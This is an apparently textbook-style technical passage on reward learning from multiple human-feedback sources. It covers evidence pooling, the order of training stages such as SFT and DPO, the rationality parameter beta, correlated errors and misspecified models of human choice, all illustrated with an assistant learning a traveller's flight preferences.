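Evidence is private if only one program reads it, as when one program reads Alice's booking history and another reads messages. A ranking that the assistant sends to both programs is shared. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons share that evidence too, even if one of them also learns from demonstrations. The simplest safe arrangement is to keep shared feedback away from the separate programs, pool their private evidence by multiplication, and then update the pooled result once on the shared feedback.

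A system that holds one belief and updates it exactly doesn't need to distinguish between evidence that comes before pooling and evidence that comes after. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proposes a method for robots that uses the posterior from demonstrations as the prior for rankings.

A fixed set of demonstrations and rankings gives the same posterior regardless of the order in which their likelihoods are multiplied. This assumes that the person's answers depend only on their goal and the options they are shown. If giving a demonstration changes how they answer later questions, the order in which the evidence is collected changes the evidence.

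Order also matters when the robot chooses its questions. The paper argues that collecting demonstrations first gives at least as much information as collecting them last. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but a robot that has already seen one can ask better questions. If Alice's bookings already show which fares she prefers, the assistant can ask about night flights instead. The argument is straightforward for a single question but less secure for a series, because the robot picks each question without planning the later ones, which doesn't always produce the most informative series.

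### Why training in stages can depend on order

Developers of language models commonly train on demonstrations first and rankings second, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes. Each stage changes the same parameters to suit its own objective, and the trained model does not store a separate likelihood for each stage.

The earlier model learned from travel agents' emails to recommend the day flight 20% of the time. Training it on rankings, with a penalty for moving away from the email-trained model, raised the figure to 69%, so the result reflected both kinds of evidence. Training on the rankings first and the emails second can lose the rankings' influence, because the usual objective for demonstrations rewards only a match with the emails. If training on the emails runs to its optimum, the model recommends the day flight 20% of the time, whatever the rankings were. If training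 stops early, the figure lies somewhere between the rate after the rankings stage and 20%, depending on the number of steps.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove a version of this for direct preference optimisation (DPO) followed by training on demonstrations. For some data, a gap remains between the final model and the best possible trade-off between the two objectives, however long each stage lasts. The theorem uses a simplified model and does not cover the usual order, with demonstrations first. In that order, the penalty preserves some of what the model learned, but Fernando and colleagues argue that it can't prevent forgetting, because the rankings concern different requests from the demonstrations.

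Reversing the order can even change the objective, because DPO measures changes against a reference model. Fernando and colleagues use the model trained on demonstrations as the reference when demonstrations come first, and a model trained on the preferred responses in the ranking data when DPO comes first. Some later stages also train on text the model itself generates, so earlier stages change their training data. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives this as a reason why swapping two stages generally produces a different model.

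Reversing the order of two training stages can change how much the second weakens the first. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) applied DPO to helpfulness rankings and harmlessness rankings in both orders. The second stage reduced the average preference margin from the first by 69% when helpfulness came first and by 24% when harmlessness came first. A single sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages, so *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training paths, including two with the same three stages in different orders.

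Fernando and colleagues avoid separate stages by randomly choosing either a ranking or a demonstration at each training step. They prove that, in the same simplified model, the shortfall then shrinks towards zero as training continues. The probability of choosing a ranking sets the trade-off between the two objectives, so developers still have to decide how much the rankings should count.

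## How much weight each source should get

Developers who train on rankings and demonstrations have to choose how much weight to give each, and so does an assistant that pools Alice's bookings with her instructions. Researchers use the word "weight" for four different quantities.

| Kind of weight | Where it enters | What a value of 0.5 for the bookings means |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the source's model is right | Coefficient in a linear pool | The bookings model has an even chance of being right |
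| Exponent | Power of the source's likelihood | Two bookings count as one |
| Rationality coefficient β | Inside the Boltzmann formula | Alice picks an option that is one point better 62% of the time |
| Multiplier | Factor on the inferred reward function | One point under that reward function counts as half a point |

β is easy to confuse with an exponent on the likelihood because lowering either one usually weakens the evidence, but they can give different results. Suppose Alice picks a day flight over a night flight. The day flight is 2 points better under one goal, and the flights are equal under another. With β = 1, her pick has probability 0.88 under the first goal and 0.5 under the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.76. Lowering β to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.5, and the ratio to 1.46. Keeping β at 1 and applying an exponent of 0.5 instead gives the square root of 1.76,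 which is 1.33. If the second goal made the night flight 2 points better, both methods would give 2.72, so a test on exactly opposite goals would miss the difference.

The difference between lowering β and using an exponent matters more as evidence builds up. If Alice picks the day flight 88% of the time, an assistant that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 2 points. One that assumes β = 0.5 infers 4 points, because a careless chooser needs a bigger gap to reach 88%. Keeping β at 1 and adding an exponent of 0.5 leaves the estimate at 2 points, but the assistant then needs twice as many choices to become equally confident. So β suits noisy evidence, while an exponent suits evidence that partly repeats itself.

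The assistant applies a multiplier later, after inferring a reward function from each source. In the dollars-and-hours example, adding the two reward functions with equal multipliers favoured the $2 flight, but doubling the multiplier on the request's reward function favours the $6 flight. If the multipliers are the probabilities of the two reward functions, the sum is the expected score under a linear pool. But a point must then be worth the same under both reward functions, and Alice's choices alone can't guarantee that.

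### What choices reveal about β

In the Boltzmann formula, β and the reward always appear multiplied together. A traveller with β = 2 and a gap of 1 point chooses exactly like one with β = 1 and a gap of 2 points. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* makes this point about the logit model, the economists' name for the same formula. Data from such a model can determine only the product of the scale and each taste, so economists commonly set the scale to 1. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists and matters when somebody applies the model in a specific context. According to the description of *logitr* (2022), a software package for these models, infinitely many combinations of tastes and noise give the same choice probabilities.

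A wrong β can still do harm if the prior limits the size of the rewards. For example, an assistant that knows a low fare is worth exactly one point to Alice can't make up for a wrong β by changing the reward.

If two sources share a reward function, comparing them gives the ratio of their β values. Suppose Alice prefers the day flight in 88% of her rankings but books it on only 73% of her trips. The natural logarithms of the odds are 2 and 1, so β must be twice as high for the rankings as for the bookings, whatever the day flight is worth to her. *Relatively Rational* uses this idea to learn the ratios between several trainers' β values without calibration data.

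Travel researchers combine actual and stated choices in the same way. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) fits one set of tastes to the trips 100 people made and to their answers about hypothetical trips, but gives the answers a separate scale. A scale below 1 means the answers are noisier than the actual trips.

The ratio is meaningful only if both models are right. With a single preference, any two percentages above 50% fit some ratio, but a second preference provides a check. If the log-odds for low fares are 1 in Alice's rankings, they should be 0.5 in her bookings. If they are 3 in her bookings, no single ratio fits both preferences, so at least one model is wrong or the sources don't share a reward function. In the earlier example, Alice's words gave night flights a weight of −5 and her bookings gave them +5, so the ratio would have to be negative.

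Estimating β itself, rather than just a ratio, requires something of known value. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) attaches known payments to the options. Suppose a $20 refund on the day flight raises the share of day flights Alice chooses from 73% to 88%. The refund adds 1 to the log-odds, so β is 1 per $20. The log-odds were already 1 without the refund, so the daytime departure must be worth $20 to her. This assumes that she treats the refund like any other part of the flight's value.

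### Calibrating β on a known goal

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) ask people to give feedback according to a known reward function, then choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. They do this separately for each kind of feedback, since a demonstration may be much harder to give than a comparison. Earlier researchers had usually set β to 1 or some other constant for every kind.

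The researchers ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where the reward function gives each of four colours a score. The system fitted β using five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more. The researchers tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the person chooses when a robot should halt. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as someone who knows the true reward function and 1 means doing no better than random.

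When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1 and about the same regret as the true β. The fitted values were off by 0.05 to 0.06 on average.

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people who made systematic mistakes. Fitting β to demonstrations helped when people neglected the future or focused on the most intense moments, but not when they misjudged the chance of good outcomes. For people who both neglected the future and focused on intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 when the system was given the exact biases. Fitting β can therefore compensate for some errors that the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe, but no value of β can describe others.

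In a user study on the same kind of grid, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the grid at six steps per second and having the marker keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. They fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to optimal. The clearest improvement came when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

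The study is small, and its 35 trials are not independent because each person contributed five. The participants also pursued scores shown on a screen. Alice may be more careful, or less honest with herself, when she books a flight she will have to take. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that estimating β without giving people a goal is still an open problem.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

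Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among those that fit the feedback best, whatever β the system assumes. Assuming too low a β then only makes the system less confident than it could be. They also prove that if the person makes a mistake that lowers the reward by d points, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−β · d), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

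Suppose Alice takes the day flight on nine trips out of ten. Either she minds night flights, with a gap of one point, or she doesn't care. The correct β is 2.2, so she picks the better flight 90% of the time if she minds. The likelihood ratio in favour of minding is then

0.9⁹ · 0.1 / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 40

If the assistant assumes β = 1, the ratio is 16, which is weaker evidence but still favors the right conclusion. If it assumes β = 10, the one slip outweighs the nine day flights and the ratio drops to about 0.05, so the assistant concludes by odds of more than 20 to 1 that Alice doesn't care.

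*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model that limits this damage by assuming that the person follows the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. The probability of a mistake between two options is then at least 0.05, however high β is. With β = 10, Alice's ten trips now favour minding night flights by 32 to 1. The 90% is a weight in the sense of a probability that the formula is right, but it applies to each answer separately.

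Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when there is no good estimate of β. This advice is sound for a single source, but less so when an assistant combines several. If the assistant underestimates β for Alice's rankings but not for her bookings, the bookings get too much weight. The advice can also fail when the system chooses its own questions. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, but the system assumed 1 for both. It did worse mainly because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback.

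### When a comparison tells more than a demonstration

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations give more information than comparisons only when people are fairly reliable. When reliability (β) was low, comparisons gave more information, even though β was the same for both and a demonstration is a choice from many more options.

Most of the options in a demonstration may reveal little about what the person wants. Suppose Alice wants one of four things, all equally likely: a day flight, a night flight, an aisle seat or a window seat. Ten tickets are on sale. Four of them match her possible wishes, one for each wish, and each scores 1 point under the wish it matches, −1 under the opposite wish and 0 under the other two. The other six tickets score 0 under every wish. The assistant can watch her choose from all ten, or ask her to compare the day ticket with the night ticket. The table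 shows the average information from each method in bits, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss.

| β | Choice from all ten tickets | Comparison of two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.49 |

At β = 0.5, Alice usually picks one of the six tickets that reveal little about her wish, and the comparison rules those out. At β = 3, she usually picks the ticket she wants, but the comparison provides no useful information if she only cares about seats. Ghosal and colleagues therefore criticise the common practice of always collecting demonstrations first and then refining with comparisons. Which to collect first depends on how reliable the person is at each.

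### Teachers with different expertise

When several people give feedback, each can have a different β. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that is given every teacher's β in advance. Before each question, the system calculates how accurate its belief would be on average after each teacher's answer, then asks the teacher whose answer is expected to improve that accuracy most. This method did better than always asking the most rational teacher.

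A higher β is not always a reason to give a source more weight, because a less rational teacher's mistakes can reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Suppose the assistant knows that Alice prefers day flights but not whether she prefers them by 1 point or 3. A colleague who knows her tastes and answers with β = 5 would pick the day flight more than 99% of the time in either case. A colleague with β = 0.5 would pick it 62% of the time if the gap is 1 point and 82% if it is 3, so a few dozen answers from this second colleague would reveal far more about the gap. The first colleague would be the better one to ask if the assistant only needed to know which flight she prefers.

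In practice, the system has to estimate the β values itself. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) lets β depend on both the teacher and the question, so the system has to learn who is reliable about what. Alice's assistant at work may know her budget well but not how she sleeps on planes. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) also lets β vary with the situation. It discusses earlier work that estimated annotators' competence and the difficulty of the task together, since a hard item can make even a competent annotator do badly.

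Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate β for every comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that a known cognitive bias influenced the chosen answer, and β becomes

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, with training data in which the biased answer won three comparisons out of four. On the larger test set, the resulting model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed β and 42.4% for the model before this training.

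No fixed β could have worked here. Changing β equally for all comparisons rescales the learned scores without reordering them, so the majority's answer still comes first. The new method worked because the judge could tell biased answers from correct ones. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where it was close to guessing.

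The comparisons were simulated, and the questions had correct answers. Alice's taste for night flights has no correct answer, so a judge that dismissed her bookings as biased would be deciding what she really wants. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They also describe their β both as a person's rationality and as a weight on each comparison. These are roughly the same when the two answers have similar scores, but they differ more as the gap grows. When the chosen answer is 4 points ahead, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 more than triples that comparison's influence on the reward model, while an exponent of 0.5 on its likelihood would halve it.

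Many systems that learn from demonstrations still take β as given. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods require designers to specify it, and leaves estimating it along with the reward to future work. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume that the system knows how noisy the expert is. They show that if the assumed value is wrong, their guarantees still hold, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed ideal.

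### Sources that share their errors

Even with the right β for every source, an assistant will be overconfident if it multiplies evidence from sources that make the same mistakes. Koliander and colleagues describe a joint Gaussian model of errors that can correct for this. In the simplest case, K sources each estimate the same number with error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ.

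The sources are equally good, so the best estimate is their plain average. Its error variance adds up K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, and divides by K²:

[K · σ² + K · (K − 1) · ρ · σ²] / K² = σ² · [1 + (K − 1) · ρ] / K

One source alone has variance σ². The K sources together are therefore worth

K / (1 + (K − 1) · ρ)

independent sources. This total is K if ρ is 0, and it falls to 1 if ρ is 1. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8, and no number of such sources is worth more than 2, because the total never exceeds 1/ρ.

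Dividing the total equally gives each source's likelihood an exponent of 1/(1 + (K − 1) · ρ). With a flat prior, an exponent of 1 (ρ = 0) gives multiplicative pooling, and an exponent of 1/K (ρ = 1) gives geometric pooling with equal weights. The correlation ρ determines where between these two rules the assistant should be.

The same correction applies to repeated answers from one person. Earlier, four independent answers in favour of the cheaper day flight raised P(F), the probability that Alice wants low fares, to 0.91. If she gave all four in the same hurried minute and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as only 1.6 independent answers. This count is a rough guide for yes-or-no answers, and with it P(F) rises only to 0.72.

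If some sources are better than others and their errors are correlated, the best weights can be negative. Suppose one source has a standard error of 1, another has a standard error of 3, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The most accurate weighted average gives the better source a weight of 1.07 and the worse one −0.07. The worse source then helps mainly by indicating the error they share, so that the assistant can subtract part of it. Negative weights are risky because they rely on an accurate estimate of the correlation.

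### What a conflict does to trust

The probability that a source is reliable should change when the sources disagree. Suppose Alice has one of two equally likely goals. Her bookings are reliable with probability 0.8 and her words, independently, with probability 0.6. A reliable source always indicates the true goal, and an unreliable one indicates either goal with equal probability. The table shows how probable each combination of reliable and unreliable sources is before the assistant sees the evidence, and how often it leads to a conflict.

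| Case | Probability | Chance of a conflict | Probability of this case with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reliable | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the bookings reliable | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Only the words reliable | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Neither reliable | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The probability of a conflict is 0.26. Once the assistant sees one, the probability that the bookings are reliable falls from 0.8 to 0.16/0.26 = 0.62, and the probability that the words are reliable falls from 0.6 to 0.06/0.26 = 0.23. Both fall because the conflict rules out the case where both sources are reliable. Raiffa's weights can't both fall, because they have to sum to one. If the sources had agreed, the two probabilities would have risen to 0.86 and 0.73.

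The goal that the bookings indicate is still more probable. It is correct if the bookings are reliable, or if neither source is reliable and the bookings are right by chance, which gives (0.16 + 0.02)/0.26 = 0.69. Multiplication gave the same figure for Alice's low fares. After allowing for unreliability, the bookings are right with probability 0.9 and the words with probability 0.8, so the odds are again 9/1 times 1/4. The updated trust in each source should therefore be used for the next question, not this one. An assistant that lowered both weights before pooling would count the conflict twice.

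The assistant would learn nothing more about either source from further conflicts between the two. Once it knows that at least one is unreliable, the sources agree half the time whether one or both are unreliable. It needs outside information. If Alice confirms that her words were right, the bookings must be unreliable, and the probability that her words are reliable rises from 0.23 to 0.75.

A third source can replace her confirmation. Suppose that three sources answer many yes-or-no questions with independent errors, and that source i is right with probability aᵢ. Sources i and j agree when both are right or both are wrong, which leads to

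2 · (agreement rate) − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1) · (2aⱼ − 1)

Three sources give three such equations for three unknowns. If bookings and rankings agree 74% of the time, bookings and instructions 66%, and rankings and instructions 62%, then the bookings are right 90% of the time, the rankings 80% and the instructions 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, so the assistant has to assume that the sources do better than chance. Two sources are not enough, because they give only one equation for two unknowns. The method also fails if two of the sources share errors, because those errors make them agree more often and so look more accurate than they are.

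### Weights that vary by question

Earlier, trusting Alice's bookings more on fares and her words more on night flights led linear pooling to probabilities that summed to 1.34. Linear weights that vary by question fail in general. Take two rival goals A and B, to which the bookings give probabilities x and y. If the bookings' weight is w_A on goal A, w_B on goal B and w_AB on "A or B", the probabilities add up only if

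w_AB · (x + y) = w_A · x + w_B · y

This has to hold for every x and y, so all three weights must be equal.

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) proposes premise-based pooling as a way around this. The assistant first picks some basic events, called premises, and pools the probabilities for each one separately. It then derives the probabilities of all other events from those of the premises. Eventwise independence now applies only to the premises, not to artificial events like "snow or wind".

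For Alice, the premises are F (low fares) and N (no night flights). With a weight of 0.8 on the better source for each, P(F) and P(N) are both 0.76. To get probabilities for the four possible goals, the assistant also needs to know how F and N are linked. If it treats them as independent, the probabilities are 0.58 for both, 0.18 for F alone, 0.18 for N alone and 0.06 for neither. Dietrich and List suggest that the assistant could also pool the correlations that the sources assume.

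Giving a source different weights for different preferences can override a point on which all the sources agree. Suppose the bookings and the instructions both imply with certainty that anyone who wants low fares (F) also minds night flights (N). The bookings give F and N a probability of 0.9 each, and the instructions give them 0.2 each. With a weight of 0.8 on the bookings for fares and 0.8 on the instructions for nights, P(F) is 0.76 and P(N) is 0.34. At least 0.42 of the probability must then go to travellers who want low fares and don't mind night flights, although both sources give such travellers a probability of zero.

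Dietrich and List prove that this problem is general. If the premises include two logically independent events such as F and N, a rule that always preserves implications the sources agree on must pool every premise by the same formula. The formulas for F and N can differ if the rule only has to preserve certainty about single premises, for example when both sources assign probability 1 to Alice wanting low fares. But if the premises are three rival goals of which exactly one is true, even this weaker requirement forces linear pooling with the same weights on each.

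The assistant must also decide which events are premises, and Dietrich and List concede that no purely formal test exists for this. Fares and departure times look basic because the developer described flights that way. A developer who described travellers as "budget", "comfort" and "business" types would have three rival goals and lose the freedom to vary the weights.

Multiplying likelihoods avoids the problem, because a source's likelihood ratio can differ between questions. If a site offered only night flights, Alice's bookings there have a ratio of 1 on whether she minds night flights, but they can still be strong evidence about her preferences on fares.

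## When the sources assume incompatible models of human choice

The programs that interpret Alice's bookings, rankings and instructions each compute likelihoods from a model of how she chooses, and those models may differ. The bookings model might assume that she cares about tomorrow as much as today, while the rankings model assumes that she hardly thinks about tomorrow. Each model may fit its own data well, but no single person could fit both, so multiplying their likelihoods doesn't produce a coherent belief about Alice.

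### Differences of noise and differences of structure

Two models that differ only in β are compatible. If Alice ranks flights carefully but books them carelessly, a separate β for each source accounts for the difference. A structural difference between models changes which option they predict she is most likely to pick, and no positive β can reproduce that change.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) makes this distinction precise. It considers a system that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice and sees unlimited behaviour from a person who may choose in some other way. The system still learns which behaviour is best for that person if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other. It learns how the person would rank all the other courses of behaviour only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational and the system is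 wrong about nothing except β. The full ranking matters when the best option is unavailable, such as when Alice's favourite flight is sold out.

Models of human choice can also differ in how they interpret noise in people's choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares machine learning research on inferring rewards with a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from choices over time. Both use the Boltzmann formula, but the economists assume that people choose optimally and look random only because an observer can't see everything they know. Suppose Alice takes the day flight on 90% of her trips. If the other 10% are mistakes, the assistant should always book the day flight. But if she had a late meeting on those trips, always booking the day flight would be wrong one time in ten.

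### How a wrong model reverses the conclusion

Suppose a night flight gains Alice one point today through a lower fare but loses her three points tomorrow through tiredness, and she gives tomorrow only a fifth of its proper weight. When she books, the night flight looks 1 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.4 points better. With β = 2.2, she takes it 71% of the time. An assistant that assumes she plans ahead properly will infer that tiredness loses her only 0.6 points. It will then book night flights for her, and each one will leave her two points worse off. Seeing more of her bookings will make it more confident in its estimate. Changing β won't help, because under every positive β her bookings imply that the lower fare outweighs the tiredness.

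*Human irrationality* (2021) describes the same mistake in a grid world with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and goes there. A system that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In simulations with random decision problems and a car, assuming the Boltzmann model for everyone harmed reward inference far more than irrationality did when the system knew the type of irrationality.

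With rankings, the doubt is about what people judge when they compare two pieces of behaviour. The usual model assumes that they compare total reward. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people compare regret, meaning how far each piece of behaviour fell short of the best that was possible. For a clip from a longer course of behaviour,

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

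where V is the total reward that the best behaviour could still earn from a given situation.

The two models can rank the same trips in opposite orders. Suppose Alice wants low fares (F) and no night flights (N), each worth one point, and the assistant shows her two of a colleague's trips.

| Trip | Flights on sale | Flight taken | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Cheap by day, cheap by night | Cheap by night | 1 | 1 |
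| Tuesday | Expensive by night | Expensive by night | 0 | 0 |

Monday's trip has the higher reward, but Tuesday's has the lower regret, because the colleague had no better option. Suppose Alice says Tuesday's was better. Under the total-reward model, she would say this with probability 0.1 if she wanted low fares and 0.5 if she didn't, so her answer is 5 to 1 evidence against F. Under the regret model, the same answer is no evidence about fares but 1.8 to 1 evidence for N. The two models agree if both clips start in equally good situations and end in equally good ones. The assistant can therefore avoid this ambiguity by asking Alice to compare two flights from the same list.

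Instructions are ambiguous in a similar way. If Alice asks for the cheapest flight, she could be stating everything she wants, or only hinting that she wants to spend less than usual, in which case her past bookings still count as evidence. Demonstrations can also be hints. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, point out that people often use behaviour, such as gestures, to communicate a goal instead of achieving it. If Alice books an absurdly cheap flight to make a point about fares, a program that treats it as an ordinary booking will overestimate how much she cares about fares.

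### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that, without further assumptions, an assistant cannot learn the model of choice from the same data as the goal. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R).

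Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. Further observation can't rule this out, because the result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Researchers often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as π prescribes. In another, the person wants only to do whatever they are doing at each moment. In a third, the person wants only to avoid doing it and always fails.

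The proof uses the fact that every explanation contains enough information to compute π. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the absurd explanations, so each is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. A reasonable explanation has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, in anchoring, an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and it would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

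The preference for simplicity can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

If Alice's bookings fit a traveller who wants low fares and chooses well, they are an equally good fit for a traveller who wants high fares and chooses as badly as possible. The code describing the second traveller is longer only by two minus signs.

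The argument only works with a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that a reasonable explanation must be much longer than the absurd ones. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on that claim.

They conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People often agree on when somebody else is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

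### What a second source adds

Alice's words can break the tie between opposite goals only if the assistant assumes something about how her words relate to her goals. Suppose she says she wants low fares. If such statements are right 80% of the time, hers is 4 to 1 evidence for low fares, but if they are right only half the time, it is no evidence. Speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to her bookings and words together. A traveller who wants high fares, chooses badly and always says the opposite of what she wants would produce the same record.

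Once the assistant trusts one source, it can use that source to find biases in another. In the night-flight example, the bookings show only that the penalty for tiredness times the weight Alice gives to tomorrow is 0.6. If her words establish that the penalty is three points, the weight must be 0.2.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who stays in against a confident opponent. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win it. Staying in serves the first goal if she judges her chances by her cards and expects to win, and the second if she judges them by his confidence and expects to lose. An observer who could see which she relied on could tell what she wanted, but would first have to know what each part of her thinking represents, and working that out for a human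 brain is itself hard.

Armstrong later proposed using people's preferences about their own preferences. If Alice wishes she would stop giving in to cheap night flights, the assistant can treat that tendency as a bias. This is attractive because the normative assumption then comes from her and not from a developer. But people's views of themselves aren't stable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Alice's statements about her preferences are therefore another source of evidence, which needs its own model of how she comes to make them.

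### How far small errors can distort a goal

Every model of Alice will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how quickly the damage grows with the error. Skalse and Abate show that a system that assumes perfectly optimal choice has no guaranteed tolerance for error. The Boltzmann model tolerates more, but it still fails if the system is wrong about what actions lead to or about the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to the discount rate surprising because researchers tend to choose that rate somewhat arbitrarily.

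By the standard used in these results, a learned reward function fails if it changes the optimal behaviour at all, even when the loss is tiny. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct behaviour. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), therefore measures the size of the error. Its distance between two reward functions is zero if both rank all courses of behaviour in the same order, and it is never more than one. The raw difference in scores would be a poor measure, because doubling every score changes the numbers without changing what Alice should do, and two reward functions with tiny scores can be close together yet lead to opposite choices of flight.

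Very mild errors in the model of human choice can cause very large errors in the inferred goal. For example, if Alice takes the day flight on 51% of her trips, she appears to prefer it, and at 49% she appears to prefer the night flight. A slight bias could explain the difference, but it would reverse the inferred goal. The mistake does her little harm if she hardly cares when she flies, but much more if she cares a lot and books carelessly.

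Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They agree that small biases designed by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward function, but they also identify assumptions under which this error is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Under those assumptions, better models of people should lead to more accurate reward functions.

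Skalse and Abate object that many of these results require strong log-concavity, which means roughly that the likelihood falls steeply on every side of its peak. Hong and Bhatia leave open whether this usually holds. The condition becomes doubtful when people almost always make the same choice. If Alice goes from choosing day flights 50% of the time to 51%, the log-odds rise by 0.04, but going from 98% to 99% raises them by 0.7. The same one-point error in predicting her behaviour therefore distorts the inferred reward about 18 times as much near 98% as near 50%.

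### Comparing goals and models together

An assistant with one fixed model can't discover that the model is wrong by updating on more evidence. It can if it has other models to compare. Let m stand for a model of choice. Then

P(r, m | e₁, e₂) ∝ P(e₁ | r, m) · P(e₂ | r, m) · P(r) · P(m)

and adding up the probabilities over all models gives the belief about the goal.

Suppose tiredness carries a penalty of either 0.6 or 3 points for Alice, and she gives the next day either full weight or one-fifth weight. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 0.25. She takes the night flight on 7 of 10 trips, then complains that night flights ruin the next day. The complaint favors the 3-point penalty by 4 to 1.

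| Cost of tiredness | Weight on tomorrow | Chance of booking the night flight | After the bookings | After the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Full | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 | A fifth | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Full | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | A fifth | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The assistant ends up 75% sure that her penalty for tiredness is three points. If it had assumed from the start that she gives tomorrow its full weight, it would have needed about 18 such complaints to make the two possible penalties equally probable. But the result depends heavily on the prior probability that she is short-sighted. If that prior is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the final probability of the higher penalty is only 0.17.

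### Checking predictions for each source

The true model may not be on the list. To look for signs of this, the assistant can hold out some of Alice's bookings and rankings, fit the joint model to the rest, and measure how much probability it gives to the held-out data. It should score each source separately and compare each score with that of a model fitted to that source alone. If the joint model predicts her rankings well but her bookings much worse than a bookings-only model does, either its account of how she books is wrong or her bookings and rankings reflect different goals.

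Two rows of the table predict exactly the same bookings, so good predictions don't show that the goal is right, and no number of similar trips could separate the two. The assistant needs a case where their predictions differ. Suppose Alice pays with a card that bills her a month later, so the fare and the tiredness both come after she books. If she is short-sighted and tiredness counts three points against the night flight, she gives the fare and the tiredness each a fifth of their weight and books that flight only 29% of the time. If she plans ahead and tiredness counts 0.6 points against it, she still books it 71% of the time.

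### Cutting off a suspect source

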